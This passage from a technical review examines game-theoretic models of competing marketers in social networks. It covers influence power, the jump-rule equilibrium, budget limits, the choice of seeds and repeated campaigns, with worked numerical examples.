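Influence power is the right measure of an agent's importance when marketers can target individuals and advertising affects everyone according to the same rule. In Gentil and Bhaya's model, marketers cannot target individuals. In their three-agent example, marketer 1's advertising reaches agents 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, while marketer 2's reaches them at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

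Both marketers initially want all opinions at 0.5, where they already are, so neither pushes. Gentil and Bhaya then introduce a dispute over one agent, whom marketer 1 wants at 1 and marketer 2 wants at 0. The marketers still agree about the other two agents. The results depend on which agent they fight over:

| Disputed agent | Long-run weight | Control-aware score | Shift in opinions | Extra cost |
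|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.489 | 0.346 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.449 | 0.318 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.480 | 0.340 | 0.183 |

The shift is the straight-line distance between the final opinions and the state where every agent's opinion is 0.5. The extra cost is the marketers' combined cost in one round, starting from those initial opinions, minus the lowest combined cost they could reach by cooperating. Agent 2 has the greatest weight in the network, but a dispute over agent 2 produces the smallest shift and the smallest extra cost.

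Agent 2 hears both marketers at similar strengths, so when they compete over agent 2, marketer 1's upward push and marketer 2's downward push largely cancel there. They don't cancel elsewhere, since agent 1 mostly hears marketer 1 and agent 3 mostly hears marketer 2. The final opinions of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.68, 0.40 and 0.26, so agent 2 moves less than either of the others. When the marketers compete over agent 1 instead, marketer 2 can barely counter marketer 1's push on that agent, and the final opinions are 0.83, 0.55 and 0.41.

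Gentil and Bhaya's control-aware score predicts the shift exactly. The score is the length of HDᵢU. Here U = (1, −1)/√2 represents a disagreement between two marketers, and Dᵢ contains the strengths at which they reach agent i. H converts DᵢU into final opinions, accounting for the network and the marketers' reactions. The score therefore combines an agent's position in the network with the marketers' ability to reach it.

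However, the highest score in the table is only 9% above the lowest, whereas the long-run weights differ by a factor of almost two. The example shows that network weight can give the wrong ranking, but a marketer who relied on it here would not be badly wrong about the size of the shift.

In the model of Bini and colleagues, where marketers are nodes with fixed opinions, an agent's value depends on whether the rival already has a link to it. If every agent listens equally to every other, all are equally central, but some are better targets than others. A marketer who will end up with more links than its rival should first target the agents the rival has chosen. A marketer who will have fewer links should avoid those agents.

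This happens because an agent with links to both marketers gives each slightly less attention, and the marketer with fewer links loses proportionally more as a result. The effect is small. With ten agents, if marketer 1 has three links and its rival has two, the average opinion is 0.600 when all the targets are different and 0.607 when marketer 1 covers both of the rival's targets.

An agent's value also depends on its self-belief. *Targeted Allocation of Marketing Resource in Networks Based on Opinion Dynamics* defines this as the weight an agent puts on its own current opinion, unlike stubbornness. An agent's long-run weight is inversely proportional to one minus its self-belief. In the three-agent network, if agent 3 raised its weight on itself from 0.6 to 0.8 and halved its weights on the others, the long-run weights would change from 0.24, 0.43 and 0.33 to 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Agent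 3 would become the best target even though no more agents would listen to it than before.

That conclusion assumes that self-confident people resist their friends but not advertisers. If they resisted both, the extra influence would be harder to buy.

### The voter-model contest

Varma and colleagues find that, in the long run, average spending on an agent is proportional to its number of neighbours, which determines its influence in this model. They contrast this with an earlier contest in Masucci and Silva's *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (2014), where they describe the strategies as independent of an agent's centrality.

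Masucci and Silva use the voter model, in which each agent supports one marketer and, in every round, copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Each agent counts as one of its own neighbours, so it sometimes keeps its opinion. The probability that an agent supports marketer 1 after a round is the average of its neighbours' probabilities before that round, so these probabilities follow DeGroot's rule. If M is the matrix of copying probabilities, the sum of column i of Mᵗ is the expected number of agents whose opinion after t rounds traces back to agent i's initial opinion. This sum is the discrete-time version of influence power. Because all links run both ways and every neighbour is equally likely to be copied, an agent's long-run influence is proportional to its number of neighbours.

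For example, one hub might be linked to nine other agents who have no links to one another. If each agent counts as its own neighbour, the hub has ten neighbours and the others have two each. The hub's share of total influence is 10% before anyone talks, 46% after one round and 36% in the long run.

The contest is stricter than the jump rule, because the marketer who spends more on an agent wins that agent completely. With equal budgets, at least three agents, and no agent worth half of the total or more, a rival who knew a marketer's fixed plan could beat it by spending nothing on its least valuable agent and slightly outspending the marketer on all the others. The marketers therefore randomise. In the long-run equilibrium, each marketer's spending on an agent is equally likely to be any amount from zero to twice the budget multiplied by that agent's share of total influence. On average,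 the hub receives 36% of the money.

Average spending is the same for all agents only in special cases, such as when the marketers ignore conversation or all agents have the same number of neighbours. The mistaken belief that it is always the same may come from an error in the paper's formula for a limited number of rounds, which sums the rows of Mᵗ instead of its columns. Each row sums to 1, so the printed formula would give every agent the same average spending.

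*Advertising Competitions in Social Networks* (Masucci and Silva, 2016), which allows more than two marketers, gives the formula with the correct column sums. Average offers remain proportional to influence, but if only the highest offer wins, offers become more uneven as the number of competitors grows. In one example with four marketers, the average offer to a customer is $25, but more than half of the offers are below $14.

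*Defensive Resource Allocation in Social Networks* (Masucci and Silva, 2015) uses a softer rule, under which a marketer's chance of winning an agent equals its share of total spending on that agent. Marketers no longer randomise under this rule. The best response contains a square root, as it does under the jump rule. If both marketers value the agents in the same proportions, each divides its budget among them in proportion to their influence.

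### Estimating the network

All of these calculations require the marketer to know the influence weights. *Targeted Allocation of Marketing Resource in Networks Based on Opinion Dynamics* explicitly assumes that both firms know the network. Varma and colleagues point out that a marketer has to pay to learn the network and people's initial opinions, but they don't subtract this expense from the gain from targeting. The gain is therefore the most a marketer should pay for the information.

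In practice, marketers have to estimate influence from data. Bimpikis and colleagues cite Klout, a service that collected social network data, gave each user an influence score, and put businesses in touch with high scorers. A simpler method, which Bini and colleagues use as a benchmark, is to target the agents with the most links. This only requires counting each person's links, and in the voter model it identifies the agents with the most long-run influence. But a count of followers would miss the adviser whose only listener is a celebrity. It also doesn't show how quickly opinions spread, which matters if a campaign has a deadline.

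Mistakes can be more expensive than ignorance. In the three-agent network with no rival, a budget of one unit and initial opinions of 0.5, different plans lead to these long-run opinions:

| Plan | Consensus |
|---|---|
| Best division | 0.630 |
| Equal division | 0.625 |
| Best division, but with agents 1 and 2 confused | 0.608 |
| Everything on agent 2 | 0.609 |

Dividing the budget equally among the agents does nearly as well as the best division because the first bit of advertising to each agent is the most effective. A marketer who confuses agents 1 and 2 would have done better to ignore the network and divide the budget equally. So would one who correctly identifies the most influential agent but spends the whole budget there.

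Knowing who is influential is worth more when influence is more concentrated, but the knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier simulation, ten of the 100 agents are leaders with ten times as much influence as the rest. If a marketer spends one unit on each of ten agents, its profit is 18% higher than with an equal split when all ten are leaders, and 6% higher when five are. It needs at least three leaders to do better than an equal split. If it chose the ten at random, it would typically find one leader and earn about 4% less.

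## The equilibrium of a single campaign

At equilibrium, the marketers' plans are best responses to each other. Under the jump rule, exactly one pair of plans is an equilibrium, and that pair has a simple formula when budgets are large enough. Other models can have several equilibria, or none unless the marketers choose at random.

### Why the jump rule gives exactly one equilibrium

Suppose each agent brings in one unit of revenue. In the model of Varma and colleagues, marketer 1's payoff is then the sum over all agents of

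ρ(x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2) − λ1a1,

and marketer 2's is the sum of

ρ(1 − x + a2)/(1 + a1 + a2) − λ2a2.

The network affects the equilibrium only through influence power, ρ. Unless a budget runs out, spending on one agent doesn't change the best amount to spend on another, so the marketers compete for each agent separately.

Marketer 1's payoff is concave in its own spending on an agent because the second derivative, −2ρ(1 − x + a2)/(1 + a1 + a2)³, is always negative. Each extra unit it spends therefore adds less revenue than the one before, and the same is true for marketer 2. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that a game with concave payoffs and bounded spending has at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises.

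Rosen also showed that a condition called diagonal strict concavity rules out a second equilibrium. If there were two equilibria, P and Q, neither marketer could gain at P by moving its own plan slightly towards its plan at Q, so the sum of their marginal returns in the direction from P to Q would be at most zero at P. The condition requires this sum to be lower at Q than at P, so it would be negative at Q. At least one marketer could then gain at Q by moving back towards P, so Q would not be an equilibrium.

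To check the condition, Varma and colleagues look at how spending changes marginal returns. A marketer's own spending always lowers its marginal return. Its rival's spending can raise or lower it. For marketer 1 this cross-effect is

ρ(2x − 1 + a1 − a2)/(1 + a1 + a2)³,

and for marketer 2 it is the same number with the opposite sign. The two cancel when added, and only the negative effects of the marketers' own spending remain. They cancel because the revenue from an agent always adds up to ρ, however the marketers split it. In practical terms, competition raises the marginal return of whichever marketer ends up ahead with an agent and lowers that of the other by the same amount.

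### Where opinion lands

If both marketers spend on an agent and neither budget runs out, each one's marginal return equals its unit cost:

ρ(1 − x + a2)/(1 + a1 + a2)² = λ1

ρ(x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2)² = λ2.

Adding the equations gives 1 + a1 + a2 = ρ/(λ1 + λ2). Putting this back into each equation gives the equilibrium:

a1 = λ2ρ/(λ1 + λ2)² − x

a2 = λ1ρ/(λ1 + λ2)² − (1 − x).

For example, suppose an undecided agent (x = 0.5) has an influence power of 3, and advertising costs marketer 1 twice as much as marketer 2 (λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.5). Marketer 1 spends 1.5/2.25 − 0.5, or 0.17, and marketer 2 spends 3/2.25 − 0.5, or 0.83. The agent's opinion falls to (0.5 + 0.17)/2 = 1/3.

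Marketer 1 loses support despite advertising, but it would earn slightly less if it stopped. Its profit is 3 × 1/3 − 0.17 = 0.83. If it spent nothing while marketer 2 still spent 0.83, the opinion would fall to 0.27 and marketer 1's profit to 0.82.

The final opinion doesn't depend on x or ρ. Dividing x + a1 by 1 + a1 + a2 leaves

η = λ2/(λ1 + λ2),

the cost-ratio share. With these costs η is 1/3, and an agent ends up there whenever both marketers spend on it:

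| Influence power | Opinion before | Marketer 1 spends | Marketer 2 spends | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 2.57 | 0.33 |

Influence power therefore determines how much the marketers spend on a contested agent, but not who wins. The sum x + a1 is proportional to influence power ρ, so marketer 1's spending a1 can grow much faster than ρ. Doubling the undecided agent's influence power from 3 to 6, for example, multiplies a1 by five. Varma and colleagues describe equilibrium spending itself as increasing in proportion to influence power, which is not strictly correct.

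The agent's initial opinion affects only how much each marketer spends. If x is 0.1 higher, marketer 1 spends 0.1 less, marketer 2 spends 0.1 more, and the agent's opinion after the campaign is the same. Existing support is therefore worth only the advertising it saves marketer 1, which is λ1 per unit of opinion, however influential the agent is. This follows from the jump rule's assumption that an old opinion has the same weight as one unit of advertising. If loyal customers were harder to persuade than this rule assumes, existing support would be worth more.

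Suppose the agents in the three-agent network all start at 0.5, the horizon is long, and the unit costs are 0.2 for marketer 1 and 0.1 for marketer 2. Marketer 1 spends 0.30, 0.95 and 0.59 on agents 1, 2 and 3, and marketer 2 spends 1.09, 2.40 and 1.67. All three opinions immediately jump to 1/3. Because the agents already agree when they start talking, their conversation has no effect on the outcome.

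The marketers spend 1.83 and 5.17 units in total. They would spend the same amounts in any other three-agent network with these costs and starting opinions, as long as both advertised to everyone, because influence powers always add up to the number of agents. The network affects only how each marketer divides its advertising among the agents.

Marketers compete most intensely when their costs are similar. For an agent with an influence power of 3 and λ1 = 1, the sum x + a1 is 0.67 when the rival's unit cost is 0.5, 0.75 when it is 1, and 0.67 when it is 2. When costs differ widely, the less efficient marketer has less reason to compete and the more efficient one has less need to.

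### When a marketer stays out

In their later paper on repeated campaigns, Varma and colleagues work out exactly when each marketer advertises to an agent. The threshold is an influence power of λ1 + λ2.

If nobody is advertising to an agent yet, the first bit of spending earns marketer 1 a return of ρ(1 − x) and marketer 2 a return of ρx. These returns add up to ρ. When ρ is greater than λ1 + λ2, at least one of them must exceed the corresponding cost, so somebody always advertises. When ρ is smaller, there is a range of opinions for which neither marketer does:

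1 − λ1/ρ < x < λ2/ρ.

With unit costs of 1 and 0.5, the threshold for influence power is 1.5, so an agent with an influence power of 1 is below it. Neither marketer spends anything on this agent if the agent's opinion is under 0.5. Above 0.5, marketer 2 advertises alone and spends √(ρx/λ2) − 1. The two marketers never both advertise to such an agent, because 1 + a1 + a2 would have to equal ρ/(λ1 + λ2), which is less than 1.

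Above the dividing line, a marketer may still ignore an agent who already strongly favours it. For an influence power of 3, marketer 1 spends nothing on an agent whose opinion x is at least 2/3. Marketer 2 then advertises unopposed but stops before lowering the opinion to 1/3. For example, an agent who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.39. Above an influence power of 4.5, both marketers advertise to the agent whatever its opinion.

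### When budgets run out

The formula assumes that marketers can afford to spend as much as they want, which they often can't. In the 15-agent example of Varma and colleagues, each marketer has a budget of 10 and a unit cost of 0.1. Without the budget limits, each would spend about 30.

As in the best response, a limited budget adds an amount μ to a marketer's unit cost, so the formulas still hold with λ1 + μ1 and λ2 + μ2 in place of λ1 and λ2. Each marketer's μ is the same for all agents, so all agents who receive advertising from both marketers still end up with the same opinion. Higher revenue per agent acts like a lower unit cost, so a marketer who earns twice as much from each customer behaves as if its advertising cost half as much.

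If both marketers spend their whole budgets, B1 and B2, and both advertise to all N agents, the common opinion is

(X + B1)/(N + B1 + B2),

where X is the sum of the opinions before the campaign. If the three agents start at 0.5 and the budgets are 2 and 1, everyone ends up at 3.5/6, or 0.58. Marketer 1 divides its budget into 0.34, 1.02 and 0.64, and marketer 2 divides its into 0.10, 0.59 and 0.32.

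The starting opinions now affect the outcome, but only through their average. A marketer with existing support spends its whole budget anyway, because it would like to spend more than it has, so the support increases its market share instead of reducing its spending. The network still has no effect on who wins.

### More than two marketers

*Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks* (Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar, 2023) extends the uniqueness result to any number of marketers with fixed budgets. Each agent divides one unit of opinion among the marketers. If an agent's initial opinion of marketer j is xj and j spends aj on that agent, the agent's opinion of j after the campaign is (xj + aj) divided by one plus all marketers' total spending on that agent. Each marketer's reward is concave in its own spending and convex in its rivals' spending, and the rewards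 sum to a constant. Together, these three properties imply Rosen's condition.

The game has many campaigns, but each campaign reaches a new group of people whose opinions don't depend on earlier campaigns. If the marketers know in advance who these people will be, K campaigns with n agents each are equivalent to one campaign with nK agents, and the single-campaign result applies. If there are more than two marketers, however, they may not reach the equilibrium by taking turns playing best responses.

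If the marketers also pay unit costs and their budgets are large, the equations for two marketers extend easily. When all m marketers advertise to an agent, marketer j ends up with the share

1 − (m − 1)λj/(sum of all unit costs).

With two marketers, this is the cost-ratio share. With more, an inefficient marketer can drop out. For example, if a third marketer with a unit cost of 0.5, the same as marketer 2's, also competes for the earlier agent with an influence power of 3, the formula gives marketer 1 a share of 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, so it should not advertise. If the agent starts equally divided among the three, marketers 2 and 3 spend 1.15 each and finish with 0.45 each. Marketer 1 keeps 0.10, compared with 1/3 when it had one rival.

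When campaigns reach the same people repeatedly, spending in one campaign changes people's opinions at the start of the next. *Open-Loop Equilibrium Strategies for Dynamic Influence Maximization Game Over Social Networks* (Etesami, 2021) proves that an equilibrium still exists if marketers fix all their spending in advance and some weighted sum of their payoffs is jointly concave in all their spending plans. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria.

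### When equal rivals split the audience

In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, two firms each have a budget of one unit. Firm A's payoff is its average long-run awareness, which equals (1 − α)/n times the sum of c × h(a, b) over all agents. Here c is the agent's absorption centrality, a and b are the two firms' spending on that agent, and h is the contest success function a^s/(a^s + b^s + δ).

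When s is at most 1, both firms always choose the same plan. For example, when s = 1, firm A's marginal return on an agent is c(b + δ)/(a + b + δ)², and firm B's is c(a + δ)/(a + b + δ)². At equilibrium, each firm's marginal return is equal across the agents it targets. If both firms target the same agents, the ratio of their returns, (b + δ)/(a + δ), must therefore be the same for every agent. If the ratio were above 1, firm B would outspend firm A on every agent, which is impossible with equal budgets. A ratio below 1 is impossible for the same reason, so a = b for every agent. In the three-agent network with α = 0.5 and δ = 1, each firm spends about 0.25, 0.49 and 0.26 on agents 1, 2 and 3.

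When s is above 1, small amounts of advertising have very little effect, so a firm shouldn't spread its budget thinly. For an agent with no rival advertising, each extra unit of spending has more effect than the last until spending reaches (δ(s − 1)/(s + 1))^(1/s). This is 0.58 when s = 2 and δ = 1, so a firm with a budget of one unit can spend more than this on at most one agent. If it has spent less than this on each of two agents, it can do better by moving money from one to the other.

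Both firms then want to concentrate their money, but not on the same people. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that if enough agents are almost as central as the most central one, the firms do not choose the same plan in any equilibrium without randomisation. They also construct an equilibrium in which the firms target different people. One firm chooses the plan that would be best in a market without competition, and the other firm's best response is to target other people.

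In their example, 11 agents form a network with two connected hubs, with s = 2, δ = 1 and α = 0.5. The hubs have centralities of 4.96 and 4.26, and the other nine agents have centralities of about 1.4. Each firm puts its whole budget on one hub. A firm alone on a hub gets half of the marketers' messages there, and two firms on the same hub get a third each. Average awareness of a firm's brand across the network is therefore:

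| | Rival on hub 1 | Rival on hub 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm on hub 1 | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Firm on hub 2 | 9.7% | 6.5% |

Whichever hub its rival chooses, a firm does better on the other one. This gives two equilibria without randomisation, which differ only in which firm gets the better hub. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each firm chooses hub 1 with probability (3c1 − 2c2)/(c1 + c2), or 0.69. In that equilibrium, the firms choose the same hub 57% of the time, and each achieves an expected awareness of 8.7%. Each firm would prefer that they choose different hubs, even if it got the worse one.

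Bimpikis and colleagues consider the split more likely in practice. It remains an equilibrium if one firm commits to its plan before the other, whereas the randomised equilibrium does not. The firm that moves first takes the better hub.

Equal firms can therefore get unequal results. In the example, the firm on hub 1 has 1.16 times as much awareness as its rival. For δ = 1 and s of at least 1.5, Bimpikis and colleagues show that some large networks have equilibria in which the ratio is at least 3/2. This type of two-hub equilibrium cannot produce a higher ratio when δ = 1. If hub 1 were more than 1.5 times as central as hub 2, the firm on hub 2 would rather share hub 1, because a third of hub 1's centrality would be more than half of hub 2's. With hub 1's centrality at 4.96, for example, this would happen if hub 2's were below 3.31.

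This inequality requires a status quo from which both firms can take awareness. When two identical firms compete for a fixed total, every equilibrium gives each firm half. The inequality also requires s to be above 1, and Bimpikis and colleagues leave open which values of s describe real advertising. To decide whether to avoid its rival's customers, a firm would have to measure whether its first advertisements to a person are more or less effective than later ones.

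### A common objective for competing marketers

In Gentil and Bhaya's model, where each marketer chooses how hard to push in each round, the equilibrium is instead unique because the marketers behave as if they were all minimising the same function, even when their goals conflict.

Such a function is an exact potential. Whenever one marketer changes its push and the others don't, the potential changes by exactly as much as that marketer's own cost. A set of pushes is therefore an equilibrium if no marketer can lower the potential on its own. For any number of marketers, the potential is

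Φ(u) = uᵀSu + 2uᵀ(Bᵀz − v).

Here u lists the marketers' pushes, z lists the opinions agents would hold in the next round if no one pushed, and each column of B describes one marketer's reach. Each entry of v measures the incentive a marketer's goal gives it to raise the opinions of the agents it reaches. The matrix S is BᵀB plus a diagonal matrix of the marketers' penalties for pushing. Because every penalty is positive, Φ is strictly convex and has a single minimum, where Su = v − Bᵀz.

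For example, take the earlier dispute in which marketer 1 wants agent 1 at 1 and marketer 2 wants it at 0, with all opinions at 0.5 and penalties of 1. The equilibrium solves two equations:

2.29u1 + 0.80u2 = 0.5

0.80u1 + 2.68u2 = −0.1.

Marketer 1 pushes opinions up with a strength of 0.26 and marketer 2 pushes them down with a strength of 0.11. After one round, the opinions of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.74, 0.54 and 0.44. The coefficient 0.80 measures how much the marketers' audiences overlap. If it were zero, the strengths would be 0.22 and 0.04. Each marketer pushes harder when audiences overlap because it has to counteract the other's effect on the people they both reach.

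The marketers' goals appear only on the right-hand side of these equations, so a greater conflict between those goals moves the equilibrium but can't create a second one. Earlier versions of such models assumed that each marketer had a separate audience. Gentil and Bhaya's result shows that the structure remains simple when audiences overlap.

The jump-rule game has no exact potential. An exact potential requires marketer 2's spending to affect marketer 1's marginal return exactly as marketer 1's spending affects marketer 2's, and under the jump rule these effects have opposite signs. The simplicity of Gentil and Bhaya's model is also a limitation, since marketers look only one round ahead and no budget limits their pushes.

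### Many marketers and many issues

A voter may have opinions on taxes, immigration and defence, and more than two parties may compete for that vote. Tumu and colleagues represent an opinion as a point in a space with one dimension per issue. Each marketer has a target point and a budget, and advertises in every round. Agents average their neighbours' positions on each issue separately, but use the same influence weights for every issue, so an agent gives a friend's views on taxes and on defence equal weight.

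In the long run, each agent's position is an average of the marketers' targets, weighted by each marketer's share of the agent. In the experiments with three marketers, the targets are the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that no two marketers have targets closer together than any other two.

Tumu and colleagues assume that a marketer wants to minimise the distance between its target and the average opinion. To simplify the calculation, they substitute a goal that, for equally spaced targets, amounts to maximising the marketer's own share. They present the two goals as equivalent, but their proof shows only that both have the same ideal outcome, in which everyone adopts the marketer's target. A marketer with rivals and a limited budget can't reach that outcome, and the two goals can then favour different outcomes. Suppose the targets are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each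 one unit from the centre. If a marketer has a 40% share and two rivals have 30% each, the average opinion is 0.90 from the marketer's target. If it has 41% and a single rival has 59%, the distance is 1.02. A party that cares about policy might therefore accept a smaller share to keep its opponents divided.

The paper proves that finding a best response is a difference-of-convex program. Such programs can have many local optima, but here the payoff is concave, so any local optimum is also the best plan overall. A rival's share is a sum over chains of agents through whom its messages travel, and each time a chain passes through an agent, the chain's contribution is divided by one plus the total advertising to that agent. As a marketer spends more, its rivals' shares therefore fall at a diminishing rate, and its own share rises at a diminishing rate. Etesami uses the same mathematical property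 for the jump rule. Because the payoff is concave, Rosen's existence result guarantees an equilibrium in a connected network where every marketer spends its whole budget.

Speed is still a problem in large networks, and the main contribution of Tumu and colleagues is a faster approximate method. At each step, it ignores how the marketer's spending dilutes the other influences on an agent. This turns the problem into a linear program, which can be solved quickly. The method then moves the plan slightly towards the solution and repeats.

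They tested it on random networks of 10 to 1,000 agents, with three networks of each size and a limit of 2,000 seconds per problem. The score is the improvement over a random plan:

| Method | Average improvement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated linear | 0.425 | 0.014 |
| General nonlinear solver | 0.454 | 0.010 |
| Difference-of-convex solver | 0.369 | 0.208 |
| Genetic algorithm | −2.958 | 8.973 |

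The new method comes within 7% of the nonlinear solver and is more than ten times as fast. It was the only method to finish on networks of 900 agents or more. The averages cover different networks, however, because the nonlinear solver produced no solutions above 100 agents. Improvements tend to be smaller in larger networks, so the comparison probably understates how well the new method performs.

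In 100 further networks of 100 agents each, the method gave most of the budget to the most central tenth of the agents and about the same small amount to everyone else. This plan scored 0.500, compared with 0.423 for dividing the budget in proportion to centrality. The approximation may cause some of this concentration. The true return on an agent is proportional to the share of that agent the marketer has not yet won, but the linear step omits this factor and so overstates the value of spending more on agents the marketer has largely won over.

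Smaller examples give more intuitive results. In a star-shaped network, the marketer spends everything on the centre. In another network, a group of five people and a group of three are connected only through one person. The marketer spends nothing on that person. It spends most of its money in the larger group and the rest on the member of the smaller group who knows the connecting person.

A larger budget doesn't always make planning more valuable. With three marketers, the gain from optimising increased up to a budget of 0.1 each and then fell, with a sharp drop at a budget of 10. Because all three budgets grew together, the rivals' spending increasingly determined the outcome.

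In all these experiments, only one marketer optimises and the others spend at random, so the results don't show what happens when all of them optimise. Tumu and colleagues leave the question of convergence to future work.

### Choosing people instead of amounts

Marketers can't always divide their spending finely. For example, a company that wants celebrity endorsements must either hire a given celebrity or not. In *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions* (Johnson, George and D'Souza, 2017), each marketer chooses a set number of people, called seeds. A seed starts out fully in favour of the marketer that chose it, or evenly divided between them if several did. Everyone else starts with a very weak opinion of every marketer. People then average their neighbours' opinions for T rounds, and each marketer's payoff is its average share of people's final opinions.

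If T is long enough for people to reach a consensus, there is always an equilibrium without randomisation. Everyone ends up with the same opinion, so a seed's value depends only on its total influence, not on which people it influences. An equilibrium results when the marketer with the largest budget chooses the most influential people and the others then choose their best responses in order of budget size. Johnson and colleagues show that none of the earlier marketers will want to change their choices afterwards.

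If the conversation stops earlier, such an equilibrium may not exist. The smallest counterexample given has two marketers with one seed each and a single round of conversation. Five people sit in a circle, and each influences the next person clockwise. Each also has two followers of their own, for 15 people in total.

If the marketers choose people who aren't next to each other in the circle, each wins half of total opinion. But either can do better by moving to the person immediately clockwise of the rival's seed, who would otherwise have adopted the rival's opinion. This move gives the marketer 51.1% of total opinion and the rival 48.9%. The rival's best reply is to move to the next person clockwise, and the two can keep replying this way indefinitely. The marketers can still reach an equilibrium by choosing at random.

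This chase is possible because a marketer can't hedge by spending a little on each of several people, and because someone with almost no opinion adopts nearly all of a single neighbour's opinion. Under the jump rule, marketers can hedge, and a shorter conversation only changes the agents' influence powers, so there is still exactly one equilibrium however early the conversation stops.

Whole seeds also make it harder to calculate a best response. Johnson and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every large network. A marketer can instead choose one seed at a time, always taking the person who adds the most to its payoff. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff against the rivals' current choices.

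## What happens when campaigns repeat

Under the jump rule, an agent who hears from both marketers ends a campaign at the cost-ratio share η. But firms and parties rarely stop after one campaign. In their paper on repeated campaigns, Varma and colleagues ask where opinions end up if the marketers repeatedly play the one-campaign equilibrium, and whether both would benefit from advertising less.

Each marketer gets a new budget for every campaign, large enough that it doesn't limit spending. A marketer's long-run payoff is its average profit per campaign.

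### Replaying the one-campaign equilibrium

Varma and colleagues prove that all opinions converge to η, wherever they start, if two conditions hold. Every agent must be able to reach every other through some chain of influence, and in each campaign at least one agent, not necessarily the same one each time, must have an influence power above λ1 + λ2, the sum of the two unit costs. When revenue depends on opinions at the end of each campaign period, influence powers average 1, so the second condition always holds if this sum is less than 1.

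The proof tracks the largest gap between any agent's opinion and η. Advertising never widens an agent's gap. If both marketers advertise to an agent, the gap closes at once, and if only one does, the opinion moves towards η without passing it. For example, when marketer 2 advertises alone to an agent who strongly favours marketer 1, the opinion falls from x to √(λ2x/ρ), which in these cases is never below η. Conversation can't widen the largest gap either, because an average of opinions is never further from η than the furthest of them.

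The gap also can't settle at a value above zero. If opinions differ, conversation moves the agent furthest from η closer to it. If all opinions are equal but not at η, at least one marketer advertises to the agent above the threshold and moves that agent closer.

In the three-agent network, influence powers are 0.72, 1.30 and 0.98 when conversations are long. With unit costs of 0.8 for marketer 1 and 0.4 for marketer 2, only agent 2 is above the threshold of 1.2, and η is 1/3. If all three agents start at 0.5 and reach a consensus between campaigns, the campaigns go as follows:

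| Campaign | Opinion before it | Who advertises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Marketer 2, to agents 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.44 | Marketer 2, to agents 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Marketer 2, to agent 2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | Marketer 2, to agent 2 |
| 5 | 0.36 | Marketer 2, to agent 2 |
| 6 | 0.35 | Both, to agent 2 |
| 7 | 0.34 | Both, to agent 2 |

Marketer 1 starts advertising only after it has lost almost all the support it will lose. From then on, each campaign closes about 43% of the remaining gap between the consensus and η, because agent 2 jumps to η and has 43% of the weight in the consensus.

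If no agent is above the threshold, advertising can stop at any shared opinion within a range. With unit costs of 1 and 0.5, the threshold in this network rises to 1.5, and neither marketer advertises once the consensus is between 0.23 and 0.38. A consensus that starts above this range falls towards 0.38, one that starts below it rises towards 0.23, and one that starts inside it stays where it is. The starting opinions therefore have a permanent effect only when advertising is expensive.

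When advertising is cheap, though, the marketers keep buying it in every campaign. An example is an agent with an influence power of 3 and unit costs of 1 for marketer 1 and 0.5 for marketer 2. Once this agent's opinion has reached 1/3, marketer 1 buys 1/3 of a unit in equilibrium and marketer 2 buys 2/3. The new opinion is (1/3 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/3 + 2/3), which is 1/3 again. Each marketer pays 0.33 per campaign to keep the opinion there, since marketer 2 buys twice as much at half the price. If marketer 1 alone stopped, the opinion would drop to 0.20, and marketer 1 would lose more revenue than it saved.

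Once opinions stop changing, both marketers spend the same amount, whatever their advertising costs λ1 and λ2. For every contested agent, each pays [λ1λ2/(λ1 + λ2)] × [ρ/(λ1 + λ2) − 1].

### Competing first, then stopping

Since this advertising changes nothing, Varma and colleagues propose a plan they call coopetition, in which both marketers play the one-campaign equilibrium for a number of campaigns and then spend nothing on the rest.

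They test the plan on a chain of five-agent groups in which each group has more influence on the next than the next has on it. The unit costs are 1 and 0.5. With 50 agents, opinions start between about 0.4 and 0.9, and by the fifth campaign they are all within 0.01 of 1/3. The most influential agent hears from both marketers throughout, while the last agent in the chain never receives any advertising and simply follows its neighbours. Once opinions have settled, profits per campaign are:

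| Agents | Marketer 1, stopping | Marketer 1, competing | Marketer 2, stopping | Marketer 2, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 13 | 34 | 30 |
| 100 | 33 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| 200 | 67 | 58 | 132 | 124 |

The two marketers save almost the same amount, as the formula for their bills predicts. But marketer 1 starts from a lower profit, so with 50 agents its profit rises by about 30%, compared with about 13% for marketer 2.

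The competitive phase gets both marketers to agree to stop. If the agent with an influence power of 3 had an opinion of 0.9 and both marketers stopped immediately, marketer 2 would refuse, because it would earn 0.30 per campaign forever, compared with 1.67 if they kept competing at η. For this agent, both marketers prefer stopping to endless competition at any opinion between 0.22 and 0.44, so they don't have to wait until the opinion reaches exactly η. In the 50-agent example, which lasts five campaigns, stopping after even one campaign gives both marketers a higher average profit.

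Varma and colleagues also give a general condition on how close opinions must be to η. Its proof overestimates how much the marketers spend at rest because it doesn't subtract the support they already have. As a result, when the most influential agent is barely above the threshold, a deal can meet the condition and still leave a marketer worse off than continued competition would. If the influence power in the one-agent example were 1.6, the condition would allow the marketers to stop at 0.02 above η. Marketer 2 would then earn 1.035 per campaign, compared with 1.044 from continued competition.

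### Whether the marketers would keep to it

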